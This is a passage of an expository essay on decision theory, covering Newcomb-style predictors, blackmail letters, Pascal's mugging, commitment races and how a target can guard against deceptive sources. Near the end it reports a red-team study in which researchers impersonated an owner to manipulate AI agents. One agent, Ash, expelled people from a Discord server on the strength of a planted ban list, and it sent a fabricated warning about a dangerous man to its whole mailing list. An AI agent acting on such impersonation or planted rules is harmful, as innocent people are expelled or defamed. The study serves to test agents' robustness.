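| Pay after a letter | Letter arrives, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse after a letter | No letter, loses nothing | Letter arrives, loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Paying costs an average of $990 more than refusing, all of which goes to the predictor. In an earlier version, from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an AI researcher uses the same method to get $100 million from an automated stock trader that stands to lose $150 million from a scandal. The scandal has a probability of only 0.4 per cent, so the researcher would usually be able to collect. The problem is usually called blackmail, but the letter contains no threat, and the LessWrong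 entry *termite dilemma* records Yudkowsky's own objection to the name.

Defenders of evidential theory can point out that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. The same kind of comparison favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. But it leaves out the refusers without termites, who lose nothing because they never receive a letter. An evidential homeowner who could choose her policy before any letter arrived would compare an expected loss of $10,990 from paying with $10,000 from refusing. She would decide to refuse and, like the causal buyer on Monday, would want to bind her later self to that decision.

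The philosopher Ellery Eells offered another defence of evidential theory, based on self-knowledge. Suppose a gene made people want to smoke and also caused cancer, while smoking itself was harmless. An evidential agent might avoid smoking because smoking would be evidence that it had the gene. But an agent who already felt the craving would learn nothing more about the gene by smoking, so it could smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this defence doesn't work for the letter. Even if the homeowner knows her own motives perfectly and is almost sure that she will pay, refusing would still be terrible news. They say that requiring her choice to be ratifiable doesn't help either, and that she refuses only if she is certain she won't pay, with the probability of paying at exactly zero.

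Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, give an example that needs no unusual predictor. Captors have tossed a coin and will torture John if it landed tails. He then sees a light flash red or green in each of two rounds, and the captors erase his memory after the first round. The light is red 90 per cent of the time if the coin landed tails and 10 per cent if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later flash red regardless of the coin. He is sure he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

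John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he has a 90 per cent chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, he might be looking at the flash that he rigged, so the chance is between 50 and 90 per cent. Under evidential decision theory he should pay, because paying is evidence that his chance of torture is lower. Whoever takes his dollar doesn't need to know how the coin landed or be good at predicting him. This makes the example a cleaner test than the termite letter, although it relies on disputed assumptions about how John should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. Isaacs and Levinstein show that under one rival view, the relevance-limiting thesis, paying would not be evidence of a lower chance.

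According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed argues that only an agent who would directly manipulate its own beliefs, for example by taking a pill that made everything seem fine, should count as burying its head in the sand. They agree that evidential theory doesn't recommend the pill, but still consider John's payment a mistake. They also give a version of Newcomb's problem in which an evidential agent pays $1 not to be told what is in the opaque box. If it knew, it would take both boxes whatever the opaque box contained, so the predictor would probably have left that box empty.

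### Whether functional theory has similar losses

Functional decision theory avoids the losses from the boxes and the letter, but it sometimes gives up money the agent can see. In another version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. Causal and evidential agents would take both boxes, so they usually find the million missing. A functional agent usually finds the million and takes it, but leaves the $1,000, even though it could take that too without losing anything. By Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, this policy earns about $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for taking both. Schwarz lists leaving the $1,000 among the choices that Yudkowsky and Soares set out to defend even though they look irrational by ordinary standards.

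Honest threats can also cost a functional agent money. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can release a computer virus that will cost both him and an automated trader at least $150 million unless the trader pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is quite sure that the trader will pay. A causal trader pays once the virus is out, so the researcher releases it. A functional trader would refuse, so a researcher who predicts this does not release it. If he wrongly expects a functional trader to pay and releases the virus, that trader loses $150 million, where a causal one would lose $100 million. Refusing is still the better policy if he makes this mistake with fewer than two thirds of the traders who would refuse.

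Neither example shows a way to make money from functional agents. The predictor gives a million to an agent that leaves $1,000 behind, and the researcher loses money when he releases the virus against a trader who won't pay. Nor do Oesterheld and Conitzer or Isaacs and Levinstein give a case in which an equally informed exploiter profits from an agent that follows functional theory. But the theory is harder to test, because nobody has fully specified it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that the theory needs an account of what would follow if a mathematical function gave an output other than its actual one. The theory also needs a measure of how similar two decision procedures must be before one depends on the other. Without these, an exploiter's best opportunities may lie in cases where the theory's advice is still unclear.

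A functional agent can also be wrong about how a predictor works. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor who judges people only by eye colour, having noticed that 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes. This prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure, so a functional agent should take both boxes. If it wrongly thinks the predictor has modelled its reasoning, it will take only one box and give up $1,000 for no benefit. A fraudulent predictor could exploit the same mistake, but the fault would lie in the agent's beliefs rather than its decision theory.

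### Whether predictive skill is an unfair advantage

A seller who can predict a buyer's choices has the kind of capability advantage discussed earlier, since she models him better than he models himself. A test that allows only exploiters who know no more than the agent might have to exclude her. Oesterheld and Conitzer address this by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and hand them to the seller, who never looks inside. She then knows no more about their contents than the buyer does, but the causal buyer still loses $0.25 on average.

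This technically passes the test, but the prediction contains information that the buyer lacks. If he learned that the predictor had expected him to buy the first box, he would buy the second and gain $2. If the homeowner had an independent inspection, she would no longer need to treat her own payment as evidence about termites. So both schemes require someone or something to know more than the agent, even if the exploiter does not.

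A more useful comparison is with an agent that has the same beliefs but a different decision theory. When the bookmaker has secretly seen the coin, the $50 ticket looks fair to an agent using any of the theories, so changing theories wouldn't help. When the seller offers the boxes, an evidential or functional buyer can work out from the known 75 per cent accuracy that a purchase loses money. The causal buyer knows the same figure but draws that conclusion only once he has paid, because under his theory he can't use the figure that way when deciding whether to buy. Similarly, a causal or functional homeowner refuses to pay even though she knows no more about termites than an evidential one.

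Excluding predictors would also exclude many ordinary opponents. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that players in game theory commonly model each other, and compares predicting a particular agent to judging it by its reputation. The accuracy needed can be barely above chance. In Newcomb's problem, evidential theory recommends taking one box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Soares and Fallenstein note that programmers who know an AI system's inner workings could often predict its choices, even if imperfectly.

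The seller still needs predictive skill, because the causal buyer would lose nothing if she could only guess. He could avoid the loss by becoming less predictable, or by taking his predictability into account when he estimates what the boxes contain. Choosing with an unpredictable coin flip would earn him at least $0.50 on average if the seller didn't punish him for it. Refusing to buy would earn him nothing, but it would avoid the loss even if she could predict everything he does.

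## False claims about predictors, threats and vast rewards

The predictors in Newcomb's problem and the termite letter were honest. A liar can imitate either without being able to predict anything, and whether the imitation works depends partly on the target's decision theory.

### A fraud who poses as Newcomb's predictor

Suppose a fraud offers an agent Newcomb's two boxes. She says she put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. In fact, she always leaves it empty. An agent that believes her and follows evidential or functional decision theory takes only the opaque box and gets nothing. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes and gets the $1,000 in the transparent one.

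A target who follows evidential or functional decision theory may still have chosen sensibly. Let q be the probability that the predictor is genuine and almost never wrong. Taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth about $1,000, so one box is better whenever q is above 0.001. If one claimant in a hundred were genuine, a hundred targets who took one box would collect a total of $1 million, and a hundred who took both would collect $100,000. The fraud does harm only if genuine predictors are rarer than one in a thousand and the target thinks they are more common. Since nobody has ever met a genuine predictor, a target could easily put q below 0.001, and then all three theories would recommend taking both boxes.

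She can earn more by charging for a turn. An evidential or functional target that thinks there is a 1 per cent chance she is genuine would pay nearly $10,000 to play. A causal target knows that it will take both boxes, so it would pay at most about $1,000, the amount it would get back from the transparent box.

A theory that takes more facts into account may be easier to deceive. Causal theory ignores the predictor's accuracy when choosing between the boxes, so nobody can exploit a causal target here by exaggerating that accuracy. But when the predictor is genuine, ignoring its accuracy costs the target about $999,000. An agent that ignored all information would be impossible to deceive, but it would do badly in most situations.

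The fraud can also deceive a target that follows causal decision theory, by lying about what its actions will cause. She could say that the opaque box contains $1 million and that lifting the transparent box will set off a device that burns it. If the target thinks this story has more than a 0.1 per cent chance of being true, and otherwise expects the opaque box to be empty, it will leave the $1,000 behind.

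A target can be harder to deceive if its decision theory takes an extra input. Someone falsely claiming to be a predictor might convince a target that uses evidential decision theory by showing it an impressive record of predictions, which a few accomplices could help fake. A target that uses functional decision theory must also believe that the predictions come from a model of its reasoning.

The termite letter is a clearer example. A swindler could post it to every house in town without inspecting any of them. Only an evidential homeowner is at risk, because a causal or functional homeowner would refuse to pay even if she believed every word. If one house in a hundred has termites, the evidential homeowner will pay if she thought beforehand that at least one such sender in twenty was genuine. This threshold is much higher than 0.1 per cent because a genuine sender would rarely write to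 someone who refuses. If she refuses, the letter probably came from a swindler and is no evidence that she has termites.

### A coin toss that never happened

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes another problem that a liar can imitate. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the target for $100. If it lands heads, he pays the target $10,000, but only if he predicts that the target would have given him the $100 on tails. The target learns about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

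Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but after tails, paying only loses the agent $100. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, agents using causal or evidential decision theory refuse to pay. An agent using updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory, pays because it follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. An agent using functional decision theory also pays if it evaluates policies this way, as it did when it left $1,000 in a transparent box.

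A liar can skip the toss, tell everyone that the coin landed tails and collect $100 from each target that pays. If the target thinks a predictor like this is genuine with probability g, paying is the better policy when

g × $4,950 − (1 − g) × $100 > 0,

so when g is above about 2 per cent. The lie is hard to expose, because a genuine predictor whose coin landed tails would also take the $100 and give nothing back. The target could look for other people who had received $10,000 after heads, but the liar could supply accomplices.

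Causal and evidential targets are safe only because they hear about the deal too late to commit to paying. Nesov points out that someone who knew in advance could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if they later refused to hand over the $100. A causal agent would sign if signing could still affect the prediction. So the liar can describe the deal on Monday, wait for the target to sign, and announce on Tuesday that the coin landed tails. The target then pays $100 to avoid losing $1,000.

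A reader who replied to the *counterfactual mugging* post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If an agent meets No-mega with probability p and the first predictor otherwise, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 on average and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. A liar can therefore change an updateless agent's policy by making false claims about predictors the agent has never met.

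### Pascal's mugging

The larger the promised prize, the less a target has to believe the liar. If Newcomb's opaque box might contain $1 billion instead of $1 million, a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor is genuine would be enough to justify leaving the $1,000. Pascal's mugging is an extreme case of this.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a conversation between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to reward Pascal tomorrow if he hands over his wallet today. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The promise has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

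All three decision theories would recommend the same choice with these numbers, since handing over the wallet would cause the reward if the mugger were honest. The mugger has an advantage because he learns Pascal's probability before choosing the reward. However small a probability Pascal names, the mugger can promise a hundred times the reward needed to offset it.

Pascal could have resisted the mugger's larger promises by giving them lower probabilities. He does so earlier in the conversation, when he says he might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing 100 livres but a much lower chance of seeing 20,000. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) notes that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

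But the probability may not fall that fast. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, considers an agent that gives simpler hypotheses a higher prior. It measures complexity by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the hypothesis, and halves the prior for each extra bit. The trouble is that a short program can describe an enormous number. In a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth,

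3↑3 = 3³ = 27

3↑↑3 = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987

3↑↑↑3 = a tower of powers of 3 more than 7 trillion levels high.

If each extra arrow adds ten bits to the description, the prior falls by a factor of about 1,000 each time. But the number grows much faster than the prior falls. The second arrow makes it 280 billion times larger, and the third makes it too large to write out in the observable universe.

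Yudkowsky's mugger threatens to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people unless he receives five dollars. Yudkowsky argues that unless paying is exactly as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, the difference between the two probabilities, however tiny, will outweigh everything else the agent cares about. Yudkowsky would not pay, but he offers no satisfactory rule that explains why.

The mugger may not need to claim magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, he asks for a pint in a pub and argues from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. A target that can detect lies would still have to decide how to respond to this argument.

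### What it costs to resist a vast promise

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of resisting tiny chances of vast rewards has an unpleasant consequence. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the chance of getting any extra life is less than 1 in 10²¹.

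Beckstead and Thomas call an agent reckless if it accepts all the exchanges. A reckless agent will give up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize, so it will pay Bostrom's mugger. A timid agent at some point refuses an arbitrarily large improvement to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

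Ordinary caution about risk isn't enough to protect Pascal from the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas show that risk-weighted expected utility theory, which can give unlikely prizes less weight than their probabilities, is still reckless if utility has no upper limit. Suppose Pascal squared the probability of every prize. The probability of the mugger's prize would fall from 1 in 10¹⁶ to 1 in 10³², but the mugger could promise 10³⁴ days instead of 10¹⁸ and still offer an expected gain of 100 days.

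**Bounded utility** limits how good any outcome can be. If Pascal valued nothing above a quadrillion happy days, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance would be worth at most a tenth of a day to him, and he would keep his wallet. But he would still hand it over if the mugger could persuade him that the chance was slightly better than 1 in a quadrillion. Yudkowsky's version also requires a limit on how bad an outcome can be, which Beckstead and Thomas find even less plausible, since extra years of suffering don't seem to become less bad.

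A limit also makes the value of an action depend on distant events. If many good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world may already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would add almost no value. A deceiver could therefore discourage an agent with this limit from helping anyone by lying about the remote past.

**Hanson's penalty** lowers the probability instead. The encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging* cites an October 2007 comment by the economist Robin Hanson on Yudkowsky's post. Hanson suggested that very few people can each decide the fate of N others, so the prior probability of being in that position should be roughly 1/N. The expected number of lives at stake is then about N × 1/N = 1, however large a number the mugger names.

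The penalty makes some true claims almost impossible to accept. If a claim about N people has a prior of 1/N, an agent needs evidence that is N times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to reach about even odds. For 1,000 quadrillion people, that evidence must be about as strong as seeing someone correctly call 60 coin tosses in a row. For 3↑↑↑3 people, no human could observe enough evidence in a lifetime. The penalty also gives a mugger a reason to fake evidence. If he performs a trick that the target thinks is 1,000 times as likely if he is telling the truth, the expected number of lives saved rises from about 1 to about 1,000. It also isn't clear that a penalty based on the number of people affected applies to Bostrom's mugger, who offers all the happy days to Pascal himself.

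**Discounting tiny probabilities** means ignoring any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas object that almost any outcome falls below the threshold if described in enough detail. For instance, a 50 per cent chance of ten happy years covers countless slightly different possible lives, each extremely unlikely. They suggest ignoring only the extreme best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties, but find that this leads to an especially implausible form of timidity.

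An opponent can also exploit a threshold without lying. Suppose the target ignores anything less likely than one in a million. An opponent could pay the target a cent to accept a one-in-two-million chance of losing $1 million, which is an average loss of 50 cents. If the target considers each offer separately, the opponent can repeat the offer as often as it likes.

### Threats from people who may be bluffing

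*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that Yudkowsky's version is no longer a problem if the target commits to ignoring all blackmail and accepting only trades that benefit both sides. This doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who claims to be offering such a trade, so a target that ignores threats may still be tempted by a promised reward.

Ignoring ordinary threats can also lead to losses. The warehouse extortionist, for example, demands £30 and threatens to destroy £100 of goods. He would gain nothing by destroying them after the owner refused, so he might only pretend to be committed, perhaps by claiming to have hired an arsonist he can no longer contact. An owner who follows causal decision theory pays if she thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the goods will burn if she refuses, and one who follows evidential decision theory usually does the same.

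A functional owner also considers how her policy affects who threatens her. Suppose some extortionists predict her response and threaten her only if they expect her to pay. The rest, a share d, threaten everyone and always carry out the threat if refused. A policy of paying costs her £30 with either kind, while refusing costs her nothing with the first kind and £100 with the second, or £100 × d on average. She should pay if d is above 30 per cent.

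To get her money, a bluffer has to convince her that he would have threatened her even if he had known she would refuse. He might say that he sends the same demand to every warehouse in the country and that the arsonist acts automatically. Both owners in this example pay once they are more than 30 per cent sure of a claim, but the claim is different for each owner.

An owner who refuses on principle is safe from both bluffs. But if half of all extortionists really threatened everyone, refusing would cost her £50 on average instead of £30. She also has to tell threats from honest warnings. A rival could harm her by persuading her that an electrician who honestly warned her about faulty wiring was trying to extort her.

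### The race to commit first

The extortionist has no reason to threaten the owner if she visibly commits to refusing before he has committed to anything. If he commits first, she may have to pay. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who choose purely by expected consequences can therefore end up racing to commit first. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and give in to credible threats themselves.

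His simplest example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out their steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve or crash. A deceptive driver could throw out a spare wheel and keep the real one. This would be safer than a true commitment, since the driver could still swerve at the last moment, but it works only if the other driver doesn't suspect the trick.

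Kokotajlo explains that which agent is "first" depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, not on clock time. An agent that keeps thinking may discover what the other has committed to and then have to adapt to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it understands the situation, and two such commitments can be incompatible.

In one of his examples, two advanced AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide, and B can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A insists on 67 and B on 50, their demands total 117, and each punishes the other for demanding too much.

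An agent can't bluff if other agents can observe its reasoning. Kokotajlo thinks this makes commitment races worse, because the agent then has to make real commitments quickly. He isn't certain that these races are a big problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify more work on them.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from April 2025, proposed that an agent avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

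Another reply is to make excessive demands unprofitable. Suppose two players are dividing $10, the target considers $5 each fair, and the other player demands $6. If the target accepts with probability just below 5/6, the other player averages slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 and would have done better to ask for half. The target doesn't need to know whether the other player's commitment is genuine or who committed first.

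But if the other player has already committed to demanding $6, the deal fails about one time in six, and the target averages about $3.33 instead of the $4 it would get by giving in. The target must also know how much money there is. If there is $14 to divide and the target thinks there is $10, the other player can offer it $5 as "half" and keep $9.

### Whether changing the theory only changes the lie

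The table shows what a liar has to make a target believe for each trick to work.

| Trick | Causal target | Evidential target | Functional target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty opaque box | Taking both boxes destroys the million | Taking both boxes is a sign that the opaque one is empty | The fraud has modelled the target's reasoning |
| Termite letter | Paying gets rid of the termites | The sender follows the rule in the letter | Paying gets rid of the termites |
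| Invented coin toss | The deal is genuine, and signing up now can affect the prediction | The deal is genuine, and signing up now is a sign of a favourable prediction | The deal was genuine, even if the coin has already landed tails |
| Feigned threat | The extortionist will carry out the threat | The extortionist will carry out the threat | The extortionist would threaten and punish even a known refuser |
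| Vast reward | The reward is large enough to make up for its improbability | The same | The same |

Every cell has an entry, which supports the view that switching theories only changes which lie works. All three theories need probabilities as inputs, and a liar who knows which theory the target uses can work out which probability to distort. The last row is the same for all three because each multiplies utilities by probabilities and none limits how large a utility can be.

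The strongest objection to this view is that some of the lies are much harder to tell successfully than others. A target can look under the transparent box for a device that burns money, but can't inspect a prediction that someone claims to have made yesterday. A homeowner can ask how paying $1,000 would kill termites. A liar may also not know which decision theory a target uses, and a wrong guess can be expensive. The fraud who offers Newcomb's boxes for free loses $1,000 to every target who follows causal decision theory, because that target takes both boxes. Changing the theory can also completely prevent losses that involve no lie, such as those from the honest termite letter.

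The choice of theory therefore affects how vulnerable a target is to deception, though none of the three prevents it. But resistance to one particular lie is a poor reason to choose a theory. Causal theory leaves a target $1,000 better off when a predictor is fraudulent and about $999,000 worse off when it is genuine, so whether causal theory is better for Newcomb's boxes depends on what proportion of predictors are genuine.

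## Ways of guarding one's information, and what they cost

A target has to decide which sources to act on, whatever decision theory it uses. Being more suspicious makes it less likely to act on lies but more likely to miss useful truths, so how suspicious it should be depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### When to act on a source

Suppose a shopkeeper gets a tip from a source that is honest with probability h. Acting on an honest tip earns her G, acting on a lie costs her L, and ignoring the tip changes nothing. On average, acting is worth hG − (1 − h)L, so she should act only if

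hG > (1 − h)L, or equivalently h > L / (G + L).

If G and L are both 1, the source only has to be honest more than half the time. If a lie would lose her 20 instead, h has to be above 20/21, or about 95 per cent. A source honest nine times in ten would lose her 1.1 per tip on average.

A deceiver who chooses when to lie can raise L without lying more often. Suppose the shopkeeper acts on 100 tips, 95 true and five false. Each true tip earns her 1. A false tip loses her 1 if it concerns one of her 90 small purchases, and 20 if it concerns one of her ten large ones.

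| How the false tips arise | Earned from true tips | Lost to false tips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistakes, spread evenly | 95 | 14.5 | 80.5 |
| Lies, all about large purchases | 95 | 100 | −5 |

Both sources are right 95 per cent of the time. When the errors are honest, a false tip loses the shopkeeper 2.9 on average, so she needs the source to be right only 74 per cent of the time. If the source is the deceiver, she needs it to be right slightly more than 95 per cent of the time.

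She could ignore tips about large purchases, where this deceiver lies half the time. She could also limit how much she stakes on any one tip. If no tip can cost her more than 4, the five lies cost her 20 and she still makes 75, as long as the limit doesn't reduce what she earns from true tips. The limit works even if she can't tell when the deceiver will lie. But a deceiver who knows about the limit can tell more lies that each stay within it, so she also needs to limit her total losses.

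### Arguments that are too good to judge

A skilled arguer can make a false conclusion look proven. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different ancient history. He found Velikovsky convincing, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals. He broke this cycle by reading other fringe authors, whose theories seemed just as well supported but contradicted one another. He decided that he couldn't judge arguments in this field, and he now accepts what professional archaeologists believe, however good the case against it sounds.

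Alexander defends this as correct Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true. For example, suppose a reader gives a strange theory a prior probability of 10 per cent, and would find the case for it convincing 95 per cent of the time if it were true. If false theories convince him 20 per cent of the time, being convinced should raise his probability to 35 per cent. If the author is skilled enough to make false theories convincing 90 per cent of the time, it should rise only to 10.5 per cent.

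Alexander thinks most people are right to reject conclusions that sound weird, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. He admits that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that a basic belief is wrong, though they are also more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine. Rejecting weird conclusions also protects whatever someone already believes. He points out that "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird in some circles. He himself ignores arguments mainly in fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments.

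### Checking a claim

A target that can't judge a claim might pay someone else to check it. Suppose the shopkeeper's source is honest 80 per cent of the time, with G still 1 and L still 20. If she can't check its tips, she should ignore them. Now suppose an inspector offers to examine each tip, and he passes every true one and catches nine lies in ten. If she acts only on tips that pass, she earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 on average, so she should be willing to pay up to 0.4 per inspection.

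The source can respond by buying the inspector. A used-car dealer might own the inspection firm, and also the agency that certifies inspection firms. If the inspector passes everything, the shopkeeper loses 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 per tip on average. She should rely on him only if the probability c that he works for the source satisfies

(1 − c) × 0.4 > c × 3.2,

which means that c must be below 1/9. Hiring someone to inspect the inspector raises the same question again. To stop this regress, she needs a check that the source can't influence, such as her own test drive or an inspector whom she picks at random after the dealer has made his claim.

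An opponent can also tamper with the facts themselves. *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, 2026) models games in which players can investigate a fact, change it, or plant a false value for others to find. A target may need to investigate early to learn the truth, because later it may find only what its opponent has planted. In the paper's example, the party game Mafia, players hide their roles and one of them, the detective, can investigate the others. Any player can claim to be the detective, so the others should ask which roles would have a reason to do so. Fritzen and colleagues propose a method that plans through all possible sequences of moves, but they haven't tested it. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the size of the game, which would favour the player with more computing power.

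### Asking an account to vouch for itself

A check can fail even if nobody tampers with it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and access to the chat platform Discord. One researcher emailed two of them, Doug and Mira, and claimed to be their owner, Andy. He said an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and he told the agents to ignore the impostor.

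Both agents refused. They asked for confirmation on Discord, where Andy replied from his account that he was still their creator, and they took this as proof. But an impostor in control of the account would have said the same. If an agent had put the chance of a takeover at 10 per cent, the reply should not have changed that estimate. Nobody had in fact taken over the account, so the agents were right, but their check gave them no evidence of this.

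The researcher then offered other proof, such as a photograph or answers to personal questions. Doug objected that the researcher controlled those methods and so would decide what counted as proof. That was reasonable, but Shapira and colleagues note that an owner who really had lost his accounts would have had no way to regain the agents' trust. Andy could have prepared for this by agreeing on a password with them or naming a third person they could contact outside Discord and email.

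### Relying on several sources

A target can also wait until several sources agree. Suppose each source is independently honest 90 per cent of the time, and the target gains 1 (G) by acting on honest information and loses 20 (L) by acting on a lie. Acting on one source then loses 1.1 on average. With two sources, both are honest 81 per cent of the time and both are dishonest 1 per cent of the time. If the target acts only when they agree, it gains 0.81 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.61 on average, even if two dishonest sources always tell the same lie.

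This assumes that the sources are independent. If one person controls both, the second adds nothing and the target is back to losing 1.1. With these numbers, the target should act on their agreement only if the chance that they are one source is below about 36 per cent. An opponent can exploit this by setting up several sources that look unrelated, or by corrupting something that separate sources all rely on. Doug and Mira found each other's agreement reassuring, but both had relied on the same Discord account.

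Waiting for agreement also makes it easy to block the truth, because an opponent who controls only one of the two sources can contradict the other. In the example, exactly one source is dishonest 18 per cent of the time, and the target then ignores an honest message.

### Punishing and expelling liars

Punishment can make lying unprofitable. If a lie earns an adviser 20 and a court catches one lie in four, a fine of more than 80 is enough. If the adviser is a more skilful liar and the court catches only one lie in 20, the fine has to be above 400.

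Larger fines also deter honest advisers. Suppose the court wrongly punishes 2 per cent of honest reports. A fine of 80 then costs an honest adviser 1.6 per report on average, and a fine of 400 costs 8. An adviser who earns 5 per report would keep working under the smaller fine but leave the profession under the larger one. Fines for false statements don't deter a deceiver who misleads with selected truths.

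Expelling suspected liars has the same problem. If an organisation has 1,000 sources, 50 of them dishonest, and a screening test wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest ones, the organisation will lose 95 honest sources if it expels everyone flagged.

| Share of liars the test catches | Liars expelled | Honest sources expelled | Liars among those who remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 95 | 1.2% |
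| 20% | 10 | 95 | 4.5% |

When the liars are skilful, the test removes a tenth of the organisation's honest sources but barely lowers the share of liars from the original 5 per cent, and the liars who remain are the ones good at passing it.

The United States faced this difficulty early in the Cold War. In 1947, President Truman ordered loyalty screening for all federal civil servants, and they could fail merely for a "sympathetic association" with an organisation on the attorney general's list. The purges that followed harmed many innocent people, but there were also real spies. When the government executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 for spying for the Soviet Union, many people believed they were innocent. Decrypted Soviet messages showed that Julius had belonged to a spy ring, but the government did not release them until 1995.

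If an agent cuts off sources it distrusts, a manipulator can also trick it into cutting off honest ones. Ash, another agent in Shapira and colleagues' study, followed a rulebook that someone other than its owner could edit. A researcher added a list of banned members, with alleged offences such as violence, and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed the people on the list, including some of the researchers, from the Discord server. In a later test, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and invented an emergency involving a dangerous man. Ash emailed a warning about him to its whole mailing list.

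Warnings can also be useful. When a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. Doug later warned Mira that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and they agreed to be more careful. These are single cases, so they don't show how often agents respond in such ways, but sharing suspicions can clearly spread false accusations as well as true ones. An agent therefore needs to check a warning as it would any other message.

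### Restricting channels and fixing rules in advance

Courts restrict what juries hear, partly because a skilled lawyer could mislead jurors with evidence that is relevant but easy to misread in predictable ways. By Good's theorem, a juror who interpreted everything correctly would not need this protection.

A target that accepts information only through official channels may have to ignore something true. During the Vietnam War, the CIA analyst Samuel Adams found evidence that the enemy had about 600,000 fighters, when the accepted figure was about 250,000. By his own account, a senior colleague objected even to a compromise figure of 500,000 because "it wasn't official". The CIA eventually accepted the military's numbers, and a conference settled on 299,000. Restricting the channels can stop outsiders from introducing false figures, but it gives more power to whoever controls the official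 ones, and an opponent who can influence only one channel will choose an official one.

A target can also decide how it will respond before any message arrives. For example, a company might require employees to call the phone number already on file before changing a supplier's bank details in response to an email. The employee who reads the email then has no decision to make, however urgent or convincing it is. The rule sometimes delays an honest supplier that has changed both its bank and its phone number. A fraudster who learns the rule can also get a false number onto the file months before sending the email, much as Alon and colleagues' deceiver adjusted its offers to pass tests it knew about.

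### Being unpredictable

A target that can't work out what its opponent will do may still be able to stop the opponent from predicting it. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The target wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If the target plays heads with probability x and the opponent plays heads with probability y, the target's average payoff is

(2x − 1)(2y − 1).

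If x is above 1/2, the opponent can always play tails and win 2x − 1 on average. If x is below 1/2, it can always play heads and win 1 − 2x. But if x is 1/2, the average payoff is 0 whatever the opponent does. The target's maximin value is therefore 0, and playing x = 1/2 guarantees it even if the opponent knows the target's strategy and has far more computing power.

The guarantee requires random choices. Someone who plays whatever feels random follows habits, and a good modeller may predict those choices better than the player can. A coin toss that the opponent can't see or influence is safer.

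The target also has to know the true payoffs. For example, an opponent might hide that the target loses 5 instead of 1 by playing tails against heads.

| | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
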